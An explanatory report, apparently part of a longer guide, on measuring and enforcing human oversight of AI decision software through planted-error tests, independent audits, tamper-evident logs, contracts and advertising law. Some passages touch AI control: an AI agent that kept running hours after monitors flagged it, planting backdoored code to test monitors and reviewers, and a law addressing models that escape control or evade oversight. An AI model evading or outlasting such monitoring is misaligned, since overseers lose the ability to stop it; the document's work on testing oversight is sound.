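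How rare planted errors should be depends on how often the software is wrong. Huegli and colleagues report that fictional threats and covert tests raise the share of bags with a prohibited item from an extremely low natural level to about 2–4%. A similar rate would make little difference at the benefits office, where the software is already wrong in 10% of the recommendations that officers review. But if a tool is wrong once in 1,000 outputs, planting errors in 2% of the queue makes errors about twenty times as common, and reviewers will probably do better in the test than on an ordinary day. Planting errors at the natural rate of one in 1,000 avoids this but is slow, because 200 planted errors would require 200,000 outputs.

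### How many errors are left

As with the head scans, the share of decisions still wrong after review depends on the error rate *e*, the detection rate *d* and the false override rate *f*:

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose the software is wrong in 5% of cases, reviewers catch 62% of the errors, and they wrongly change 3% of the correct outputs. In 10,000 cases, the software makes 500 errors. The reviewers miss 190 of these and add 285 of their own, so 475 decisions (4.75%) are wrong. A vendor could truthfully advertise that its customers' reviewers catch most of the software's errors, although review has barely helped. If the reviewers wrongly changed only 1% of the correct outputs, they would add 95 errors instead of 285, and 2.85% of decisions would be wrong.

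The test measures these rates only approximately. If reviewers catch 124 of 200 planted errors, the detection rate is 62%, with a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 69% (0.62 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200)). With *f* at 3%, 5.1% of decisions would still be wrong after review at the lower limit and 4.4% at the upper limit. The software alone gets 5% wrong, so even after 200 planted errors the office couldn't be confident that review reduces errors.

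The false override rate needs at least as much attention as the detection rate. In this example, correct outputs are 19 times as common as wrong ones, so a one-percentage-point rise in false overrides causes as many wrong results as a 19-point drop in detection. A tester who plants 200 errors and 50 correct cases measures the detection rate more precisely, even though the false override rate matters more. She can compensate by having experts check the outputs that reviewers changed in the ordinary queue.

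Results for individual reviewers are much less certain. If the benefits office plants errors at a rate of 2%, it plants 240 a year, which take the officers about 80 of their 4,000 hours to review. Each of the four officers then gets 15 planted errors per quarter. An officer who catches 12 of them has scored 80%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 93%. Such scores are too imprecise for ranking officers, though the office should talk to one who caught only two of the 15.

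### Software, reviewer and both together

A planted-error test doesn't show whether officers would decide better without the software. To find out, the office can compare the decisions made on the same cases by the software, by officers working alone, and by officers who see the software's recommendation. Only this comparison can show whether the office has reached synergy, the highest level in the framework by Gaube and colleagues.

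Leaving out one of the three can reverse the conclusion. A hospital that compared only the dermatologists' answers with and without CORA would conclude that doctors should use it and make the final decision, even though CORA alone was right more often.

This design also uses the software's real mistakes, so the tester doesn't have to invent any. The tester takes a random sample of cases and has independent experts establish the right answers. No officer should decide the same case twice, since officers might remember it. Half the officers can decide a batch with the software while the other half decide it without, and the two groups swap for the next batch.

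The main drawback is the staff time required. With the rates above and *f* at 1%, the office would need about 700 cases for an 80% chance of detecting that review had cut errors from 5% to 2.85%. If each case takes two officers and two experts 20 minutes each, the comparison would take about 930 hours, or almost a quarter of the officers' yearly review time. With *f* at 3%, where review cuts errors only from 5% to 4.75%, the office would need about 75,000 cases. It might reasonably decide that such a small difference isn't worth measuring, but then nobody should claim that review makes the decisions more accurate.

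Using more cases in which the software is wrong would save money, but it would again make errors unnaturally common. If the officers who work alone have relied on the software for three years, they may make worse decisions than the office did before it bought the product, and the comparison would then make the software look more useful than it is.

### Can a reviewer reject, reverse and stop?

Some checks don't depend on anyone's judgement. A tester can log in with an ordinary officer's account, reject a recommendation to stop a fictional claimant's benefit, and follow the case to the payment system. If that system reads the software's recommendation instead of the officer's decision, the payment will stop despite the rejection. The tester can then accept another recommendation and try to reverse it the next morning, to see whether the letter to the claimant has already gone out and how long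 it takes to restore the money.

To check whether an officer can stop the software, the benefits office should time how long recommendations continue to take effect after the officer decides to stop them, including any already in a queue. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed. The company's monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the agent ran for another two and a half hours before it was shut down.

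The tester also needs to know whether any output can take effect without review. Comparing two counts may reveal this. If 3,000 recommendations took effect last quarter and the log contains 2,940 reviews, 60 bypassed the officers. To find out how, she can leave a case open overnight to see whether the system approves it, try to accept fifty cases at once, or disconnect the review screen. Buscemi and colleagues include deliberate faults like this disconnection in their robustness tests, and separately list a check that the system hands control to a person when it fails. In all these situations, a recommendation should not take effect until someone has reviewed it.

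A reviewer's detection rate makes the whole system look safer than it is if some errors never reach her. Suppose 60% of wrong outputs reach a reviewer and she catches 62% of those. She then catches about 37% of all wrong outputs. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, across all the work of an AI company's agents and measuring the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Similarly, a school that uses ZeroEyes could ask the company to add images of guns to recorded camera footage and measure how often an alert goes out. A test that used only images the software had already flagged would test only the company's analysts.

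### What can distort the result

Pistillo and colleagues warn that these tests plausibly overstate how well reviewers detect errors, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* checked more of a draft when the researchers told it that errors were more common, and people may well do the same. The office can tell officers that it runs tests without telling them when. If the tests are permanent, the extra vigilance is partly a benefit, but it may last only as long as the tests do. A vendor that tests reviewers for a month before a sale will probably have measured them when they were most careful.

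Planted errors may also look artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 fictional-threat images from their own airport. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, for instance because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would leave it. The share was 65% for images of loose items in trays and 8% for bags. Screeners at that airport had detected 88% of fictional threats on average, but the researchers think this probably overstates how well they would detect real ones.

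*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a report that baggage screeners have missed as many as 95% of threats. The 95% and 88% figures come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't measure how unrealistic the images were. But it is a reason for a buyer to ask exactly what the tester planted before being impressed by 88%. The scores are more trustworthy for comparing people, since screeners who do better on fictional threats also do better on a separate certification test.

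Some decisions have no agreed right answer. If the two experts disagree on a third of the cases and the office drops them, it never tests officers on the doubtful cases, where human judgement may matter most. The office should at least publish how many cases it dropped, so that nobody assumes the detection rate for the clearer cases applies to all of them.

Reviewers can also reasonably object to an employer secretly trying to trick them. Evans and colleagues obtained the radiologists' written consent and the approval of the hospital's ethics board. Chen and Howe assumed that a clinic couldn't deceive its radiologists, so they told their volunteers about the extra targets. How the employer uses the results also matters, because officers who can lose their jobs over a missed error may share descriptions of the test cases, or reject anything slightly unusual and raise the false override rate.

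Where planting errors is too dangerous or staff won't accept it, a deployer can track real errors as people find them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests this for AI companies' own research. The company records whether a person reviewed an output and how much AI helped with the review, and later notes any defects, how severe they were and how long they took to find. This deceives nobody and takes little effort, but it misses defects that nobody finds.

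A vendor also can't assume that one customer's result applies to another, whose reviewers may have twice the caseload. Even at the same customer, a result may not hold after a software update. Suppose reviewers catch 62% of errors and wrongly change 1% of correct outputs, which cuts the error rate from 5% to 2.85%. The vendor then improves the model, and its error rate falls to 1%. Because errors are now rarer, reviewers may catch a smaller share of them, say 40%. If they still wrongly change 1% of correct outputs, review raises the error rate from 1% to 1.59%. A published detection rate should therefore come with the software version, site and caseload, and the deployer should repeat the test after any major update.

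### Who could require it, and who has published results

Regulators in other fields already require tests of this kind. Pistillo and colleagues give two American examples. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictional weapons onto screeners' live X-ray images. Clinical laboratories must analyse samples whose results are known to others but not to the laboratory, alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions.

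An AI regulator could do the same for high-risk decisions. Pistillo and colleagues want a US standards body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to draw up reporting standards for the leading AI companies. One measure they suggest is the share of AI agents' deliberately flawed proposals that staff override. A large customer could also require planted-error tests without waiting for a regulator. Medicare, for instance, could make them a condition of its WISeR contracts, since those vendors are responsible for both the software and the clinicians. Whoever requires the test shouldn't let the vendor choose the errors.

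Few published results cover people doing their real jobs. Apollo Research has planted failures to test the automated monitors that check AI agents' work at Anthropic and OpenAI. But according to Pistillo and colleagues, no one has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the employees who review what those monitors flag. Anthropic acknowledged that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. The closest a vendor has come to publishing such a result is probably Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, which used paid testers rather than customers' staff.

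The gap extends beyond the AI companies. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI for investigators who work from public sources, calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated component" of responsible AI in that field. The only directly relevant result it found came from a study with a sample of just ten, in which expert reviewers accepted deliberately deceptive threat reports as genuine as often as authentic ones. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) likewise finds that research on oversight is mostly theory and controlled studies with artificial checking tasks. Buyers who ask a vendor for detection rates from its customers' own reviewers should therefore be ready to pay for the first test themselves.

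## Who checks the vendor: audits, certificates and protected records

Suppose a vendor promises that its customers' reviewers catch 80% of errors, when they actually catch 75%. In a test with 50 planted errors, the reviewers have about a one-in-four chance of catching 40 or more by luck. If the vendor runs five such tests and publishes only the best result, the chance that the published result reaches 80% rises to about 78%. So a buyer needs to know who ran the test and whether anyone outside the company would have seen any failed tests.

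Most vendors don't offer test results at all. They offer other kinds of assurance, which the table lists roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Assurance | Who checks | What the checker sees | Does the checker measure how well reviewers catch errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's own statement | Nobody outside the vendor | Nothing | No |
| A completed questionnaire | The buyer | The vendor's answers and any documents it attaches | Only if the buyer asks for test results |
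| An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body that the company hires | Policies, internal records, interviews with staff | Not normally |
| Self-assessment under the AI Act | The vendor | Everything the vendor knows about the product | The Act doesn't require it |
| A product audit | An outside auditor, whom the vendor or deployer usually hires | The software's outputs, and whatever else the contract allows | Only if the contract includes it |
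| Continuing outside access | Outside evaluators | Working systems, logs and staff over a long period | Yes, if they may run their own tests |

The order of certificates and self-assessments in the middle of this ranking is debatable, because a certificate involves an outsider but covers the company in general, while a self-assessment covers the product.

### What a certificate covers

A questionnaire is the easiest check a buyer can make. If it asks "Do qualified staff review all high-risk outputs?", the vendor's sales team will tick "yes". Asking for last quarter's count of outputs that took effect without review is much more useful, because the vendor must either give a number or admit that it doesn't have one.

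ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI. It covers policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and the correction of problems. To certify a company, a certification body reads its documents, interviews staff and checks samples of records. Certificates usually last three years, with shorter checks each year.

Buscemi and colleagues call the standard "process-oriented" and point out that it doesn't specify how to verify compliance with the AI Act. They use it for only one of their seven checks on human oversight, which is whether the organisation has defined and documented how it oversees its AI. If the company has set a target for catching errors, the certification body could ask whether it measures its progress, but the standard largely lets the company choose the target.

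The certificate also applies to the organisation that holds it. If that is the vendor, the certification body has probably had no contact with the radiologists at a hospital considering the product. It may not have looked at the product either, because a certificate can cover a single office or business unit. A buyer can check this in the scope statement.

According to a definition in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), by the US government agency NTIA, certification means an independent body "stating that a system has successfully met some pre-established criteria". So the criteria matter as much as the body's independence. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets no minimum detection rate.

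Under the AI Act, most vendors of high-risk software will assess themselves. A vendor of software for hiring, credit scoring or public benefits checks its own quality management, compares its technical documents with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it designed and monitors the product as those documents describe. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. An independent organisation, called a notified body, assesses only some biometric systems and products that already need an outside assessor, such as medical devices. The head-scan tool would normally have an outside assessor, but the benefits office's software wouldn't. A claimant who sees the CE mark on that software might well assume, wrongly, that a public authority approved it.

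Self-assessment has advantages. The vendor knows its product better than any visiting auditor, and a regulator can hold it to its signed declaration. But the person who finds a serious problem works for the company that wants to sell the product.

In a product audit, an outsider examines one particular system. The audit's value as evidence depends on what the auditor may test and when. NTIA cites a warning from CDT, an American digital-rights group, that audits done before a system's release may miss how it later behaves in a particular setting. This applies especially to human oversight, because the reviewers and their caseloads may not exist yet.

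In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Miles Brundage and colleagues argued that AI developers should make claims that others can verify, and proposed ten ways to help them do so. These included outside audits, rewards for finding bias or safety problems, a shared record of incidents, and standards for audit trails in safety-critical systems. They also recommended a task force to work out how to conduct outside audits and how to fund them, which matters because whoever pays an auditor can usually replace it.

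### When the audited company pays the auditor

An auditor may lose a client by reporting bad news and attract new ones by being known as lenient. A two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, shows how much these incentives can distort audits and that changing them can help.

Gujarat requires many polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions in three seasons of the year and report to the state regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. There were safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would have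 cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors presumably weren't taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They chose about half of these plants at random for a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
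- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also had engineers repeat readings at plants that stayed under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, but 59% of the engineers' readings were over the limit. Auditors had reported 73% of their readings as just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of the permitted level, while only 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range.

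Across all the pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring better auditors. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The largest reductions were among the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

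The experiment made all its changes at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, for example, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even if engineers repeated some of the readings. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work, even an auditor the regulator assigned at random would have reason to skip it.

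### Could the same design check human oversight?

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries, but several features of the Gujarat system would carry over to AI. A regulator, or a large buyer such as Medicare, could collect a fee from deployers, assign auditors at random and have a second team repeat one audit in five. If every audit cost the same, the repeats would raise the total cost by a fifth.

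Deployers could also change their behavior for an announced audit, as the plants could. The plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls harder that day. A benefits office that knew its audit date could halve its officers' usual caseload for the week. Unannounced repeat visits would help in both cases.

But a detection rate is harder to measure than smoke, because two honest auditors could plant different errors and get very different results. Two competent engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar readings. In the earlier example, officers scored 85% on the easier errors and would have scored about 42% on the mix of errors the software actually made. The regulator would have to specify the mix before it could accuse an auditor of being too generous.

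Chance can also make two audits disagree. Suppose an auditor plants 200 errors and reports that reviewers caught 80% of them. If a second auditor repeats the test honestly, the results could easily differ by up to eight percentage points through luck alone, so a five-point gap in one audit would prove little. But if an auditor's results averaged five points higher than the repeats across 20 audits, luck would be a very unlikely explanation. The Gujarat researchers likewise judged auditors on many readings together.

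The biggest difference may be what happens after an honest report. Gujarat had legal limits on pollution, and in the year before the experiment its regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants studied. The law sets no minimum detection rate for human reviewers of AI, so an auditor could truthfully report that a hospital's reviewers catch 40% of the software's errors, and nothing would have to change. Independent audits of oversight would do much more good if a contract or regulation also specified what must happen after a bad result.

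### New York City's hiring-tool law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring or promotion software to have an independent auditor test it for racial and gender bias every year and to publish a summary. Employers must also notify applicants.

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement. Under its rules, this means that the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that says its recruiters give the score, the CV and the cover letter equal weight is outside the law, even if it uses the same software as a competitor that has to publish an audit.

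This makes a claim of human oversight very valuable, and the employer itself decides whether it is true. Suppose software ranks 400 applicants and a recruiter opens only the top 40 files. Among those 40, she may give the score no more weight than the CV, but the software has in effect rejected the other 360, whose CVs she never read. An outsider who sees only the employer's website couldn't tell that this had happened.

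*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for evidence of compliance and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because some may not have used such software and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can confirm that some employers complied but can't tell whether the rest violated the law.

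Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later found more audits, though not many. For *Auditing the Audits*, they collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. The search took hundreds of hours because the city has no public collection of the audits. Some employers or auditors had also replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the old one would have been lost if nobody had saved a copy.

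#### What the bias audits measure

The audits compare how often different groups advance. If 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women get an interview, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.42/0.50 = 0.84. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but New York's law requires only that employers publish the ratio and doesn't prohibit them from using software with a low one.

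*Null Compliance* found that nearly all the ratios in published audits were above 0.8. That might be because the software was fair, or because employers with worse results decided that the law didn't apply to them. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. An employer with a bad result may therefore be better off not publishing it.

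Missing information can also change a result. Suppose another 20 women in the example above applied without stating their sex, and the software rejected all of them. The true selection rate for women would be 42 out of 120, or 35%, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.70. Gerchick and colleagues show that many tools could fall below 0.8 once applicants with missing data are included.

None of this tests human oversight. An audit can report a ratio of 0.95 even if recruiters never notice when the software overlooks a degree or confuses two candidates. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research arguing that audits of a tool in isolation are incomplete, because recruiters and other software also affect who gets the job. Oddly, whether the law requires an audit depends heavily on the human's role, but the required audit doesn't examine that role.

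#### How the city enforced it

By September 2024, about 25 companies had filed audits and the city had taken no enforcement action, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Some employers had stopped using AI hiring tools.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. City staff had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The Comptroller's staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% were sent to the wrong place. This was a serious weakness because the city relied on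 complaints to find violations. Applicants who never learn that software ranked them are also unlikely to complain.

As in Gujarat, a second check of the same cases found what the first checker had missed. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and plans to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their software where appropriate. An inspector who watches a recruiter use the ranking could see whether the recruiter opens the lowest-ranked files, which published impact ratios don't show.

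### Who will audit the largest AI companies?

Several recent laws and pledges provide for outside scrutiny of AI companies, but they mainly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. A buyer of a decision-support system could easily overestimate what they cover.

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to pass a law requiring independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies this requirement to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows its published safety framework and the other requirements in the same part of the Act, and to assess its internal controls.

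These frameworks deal with catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a model that escapes control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out "with no meaningful human oversight". A radiologist approving a wrong scan result wouldn't meet this definition. An auditor might examine how the company's employees supervise its own AI agents, because the framework must address the risk that a model gets around oversight inside the company. The audit wouldn't cover reviewers at a hospital that uses the model.

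Illinois has only partly solved the problem that Gujarat's regulator faced. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the following year. Auditors aren't assigned at random, and nobody has to repeat part of the audit. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid copying or restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it, so outsiders can at least compare one year's findings with the next.

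MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that California's and New York's frontier laws have a similarly narrow focus on the most severe harms. It adds that the 2028 start date allows time to build the auditing expertise Illinois will need. Assigning auditors at random also requires a good supply of them. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms to draw on in its first year.

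California's approach is broader but requires less. CIO Dive reports that the governor signed two bills on outside checks. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and models. It takes effect in January 2027 and is voluntary, according to the office of its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), which analyses an earlier version of the bill, describes minimum standards for audits that other state laws call for. The register can help a hospital find a qualified auditor, but it doesn't require the hospital to hire one or the auditor to test the radiologists.

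Anthropic and OpenAI have made voluntary pledges that come closer to continuing access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay on slowing the development of the most capable AI. He also committed the company to admitting embedded outside evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match this, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

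Evaluators who work inside a company could learn things an annual auditor would miss, such as whether employees skip reviews before a product launch. They could also plant failures to see whether the employees who review flagged AI behaviour catch them, a test that Pistillo and colleagues found nobody had published. Their independence would depend on who picks and pays them, whether the company can remove them, and whether they can publish findings it dislikes. But evaluators inside Anthropic would not see how an insurer's staff use Claude to review claims.

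A hospital or benefits office could arrange continuing access on a much smaller scale. It could let an outside evaluator read its logs, choose past cases for re-examination and plant errors without telling managers when. The evaluator would need to keep patients' or claimants' files confidential, and she would need a contract that the office couldn't cancel as soon as the results were bad.

### Logs that reveal tampering

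An outside auditor often depends on records that the audited organisation keeps. If a manager can change those records before the audit, even a careful auditor may only confirm the manager's version. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable.

Suppose an officer at the benefits office accepts a recommendation to refuse someone's claim. The log could work as follows.

1. The software writes an entry with the time, the officer's account, the case number, the recommendation and her decision.
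2. It puts this entry, together with the fingerprint of the previous entry, through a hash function. This is a calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters, which serves as the text's fingerprint. Anyone can repeat the calculation, but if a single letter of the text changes, the result is completely different.
3. It stores the new fingerprint and uses it in the next entry, so that each entry depends on all the earlier ones.
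4. At the end of each day, it sends the latest fingerprint to somebody outside the office, such as the auditor.

If *H* is the hash function, the fingerprint of entry *n* is

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*).

Suppose a manager changes an entry from March. Its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. If she controls the whole database, she can recalculate them all so that the log looks consistent. But she can't change the fingerprints the auditor already has, so the auditor will notice the difference. She can still rewrite today's entries until the office sends off the day's fingerprint, which is a reason to send fingerprints more often.

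Signed approvals add evidence about who made the decision. Each officer has a secret digital key, perhaps on a staff card. When she decides a case, the software calculates a fingerprint of the claimant's documents, the recommendation and her decision, and the card uses the key to sign it. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, but not to create one. An IT administrator without her card can't forge her approval, and swapping a document in the file later would make the signature invalid.

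Even a perfect log of this kind proves only which account or card was used to approve each output, and when. The officer may have lent her card to a colleague, or left it in the reader while a script approved the whole queue. And her signature is valid whether or not she read the file.

The log can't show refusals that the software never recorded, so the auditor has to compare it with the letters sent or payments stopped. She should also check where the times come from, since a server whose clock is wrong will record wrong times, and nobody can correct them later without the change being noticed.

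Protecting logs from alteration matters most when they show review times too short for anyone to have read the file. If an officer opened a file at 10:14:05 and signed the refusal at 10:14:07, a manager could edit an unprotected log to make the opening time twenty minutes earlier before anyone asked about it.

Fingerprints can also stop a vendor from hiding failed tests. Before each planted-error test, the tester registers it by sending the auditor a fingerprint of the full list of planted errors and their correct answers. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the list, so nobody can use it to warn the reviewers. After the test, the tester hands over the list and the auditor checks that it matches the fingerprint. The tester can't drop the errors that reviewers missed, and a vendor that registered five tests has to explain why it published only one. A vendor could still run practice tests without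 registering them, so the auditor should count only registered results and preferably choose the errors herself.

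## Putting the promise in the contract and acting on a false one

Suppose the benefits office tests its officers and finds that they catch few errors, because the vendor has added a button that lets them accept fifty recommendations at once. The city complains that the vendor promised in its brochure to keep a human in the loop. The vendor's lawyer points to a clause that makes the signed contract the whole agreement. Software contracts commonly contain such a clause, and it usually means that promises made in brochures and sales calls aren't binding. The city could still sue for fraud, but fraud is much harder to prove than breach of contract.

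Standard terms often make the customer responsible for review. In its December 2024 terms of use, OpenAI told users to check output for accuracy, "including using human review as appropriate", and offered the service "as is". Anthropic's usage policy requires customers to supply a qualified reviewer for some recommendations. This is reasonable for a company that sells a general-purpose model and doesn't control how customers use it. But a hospital that accepts such terms has promised the vendor human oversight without getting the vendor to promise any.

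### Who promises what

A better contract gives each side the duties that it can actually perform. For the benefits office, the main terms might look like this:

| Subject | The vendor's duty | The city's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Block every refusal, reduction or stop until an officer has decided that case individually | Assign trained officers, with at most 18 cases a day each |
| Information | Show the claimant's documents before the recommendation | Keep the files complete |
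| Logs | Record what officers open and change, and hand over the full log on request, even after the contract ends | Check the log every quarter |
| Tests | Provide a safe copy of the system for planted errors | Choose an independent tester and protect claimants' data |
| Changes | Give 60 days' notice of a new model, threshold or screen, and keep the old version running until the city has tested the new one | Tell the vendor about new uses or heavier caseloads |
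| Failure | Switch off the faulty function within a day and pay for the affected cases to be decided again | Reopen those cases and repay the claimants |

The vendor doesn't employ the officers, so it doesn't promise that they will catch 80% of errors. It could promise a detection rate on condition that the city keeps to the caseload limit, which would give the vendor a reason to monitor the caseload. A vendor that also supplies the reviewers, as in Medicare's WISeR pilot, has much less reason to leave a detection rate out of the contract.

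In *Substantiate Your AI Claims Before They Become AI-Washing Challenges*, the advertising lawyers Lustigman and Greenbaum (2026) suggest similar terms, covering technical documentation, testing reports and notice of material changes. They warn that such clauses do not replace understanding the product. If a city receives the log every quarter but never reads it, it may not learn about the accept-fifty button until a claimant's lawyer raises it.

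The right to test should include a right to share the results. Some software licences forbid customers to publish performance tests without the vendor's consent. Lawyers call this a DeWitt clause, after a computer scientist whose tests in the 1980s showed Oracle's database performing poorly.

If the vendor breaks its promise, the city may struggle to show that it lost anything. When an unreviewed refusal wrongly stops someone's rent money, the city eventually pays what it owed anyway, while the claimant may have lost her flat. A fixed credit for each unreviewed refusal, say €100, avoids an argument about the city's losses. The right to end the contract without a fee may be worth more to the city than the credit, since the vendor will want to keep the customer.

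Vendors sometimes guarantee results. Pieces Technologies (2023), a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions, announced a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1%, which it "contractually guarantees". (A hallucination is false content that a language model presents as fact.) It credited the low rate partly to "human-in-the-loop supervision". A hospital would need to know what counts as severe, who counts the errors, and what it receives if the rate is higher, but the announcement doesn't cover any of these. It quotes a hospital executive who was reassured that clinicians made few edits to the summaries, but clinicians also make few edits when they don't read them.

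A small clinic can't negotiate most of this with a large vendor. It can at least ask for the log and for notice of changes, which are easy for the vendor to provide, and take a refusal into account when judging the vendor. Public bodies in the EU have a better starting point, because a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission has published model clauses for buying AI, including clauses on human oversight.

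### Evidence has to come before the claim

A false promise may break the law even if it isn't in the contract. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. A policy statement by the FTC (1984) requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim before they make it. A company without one breaks the law even if its claim later proves true, although the FTC may then decide not to sue.

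The amount of evidence an advertiser needs depends on factors such as the type of claim, the harm if it is false, the cost of gathering the evidence, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. An advertiser that claims "tests prove" something must have the tests. It also needs evidence for anything a reasonable customer would take the advertisement to imply. Approval by an industry's own regulator doesn't protect the advertiser.

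Suppose a vendor advertises that "a qualified officer reviews every refusal". That is an objective claim, and the obvious evidence is a count of refusals at customers' offices that took effect without review. The count is easy to make if the software keeps a log. A vendor that has never checked would seem to have no reasonable basis for the claim, even if every officer happens to be diligent.

The rule doesn't apply to puffery, which the advertisers' association ANA (2024) describes as obvious exaggeration and other claims that nobody can measure. "We believe in human-centred AI" is probably puffery. "Humans at the helm of all decisions" could go either way, since "all decisions" sounds countable. This gives vendors some incentive to be vague, because they must be able to back up a promise of twenty minutes per refusal but may not have to back up a promise of "meaningful human control".

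### The robot lawyer and the hospital summaries

DoNotPay sold a subscription to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer" and promised that customers could "sue for assault without a lawyer" and get "perfectly valid legal documents". The FTC alleged in September 2024 that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and hadn't hired or retained any attorneys. The FTC (2025) finalised a settlement that required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The settlement also bars the company from claiming, without sufficient evidence, that its service performs like a real lawyer. In letters to public commenters, the FTC explained that the order covers claims about any professional service, so it would also apply if DoNotPay started selling a robot accountant.

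The FTC could rely on the absence of testing and didn't have to show that the chatbot's documents were worse than a lawyer's, which is much harder to establish. A regulator could treat a claim of human review similarly and ask the vendor what it had measured before making it.

By 2024 Pieces was advertising a severe hallucination rate of "<.001%", or less than one in 100,000, a hundredth of the rate in its 2023 announcement. The Texas Attorney General's Office said that at least four major Texas hospitals were giving Pieces their patients' data in real time, and accused the company of deceiving the hospitals about its products' accuracy. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* reports that Pieces denied wrongdoing and insisted its figure was accurate. Pieces had said in 2023 that the rate was falling quickly, so both figures may have been honest.

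Someone would have to check a random sample of about 300,000 summaries, and find no severe errors, to be 95% confident that the true rate of such errors was below one in 100,000. That is almost a third of the million summaries that Pieces had produced by August 2023.

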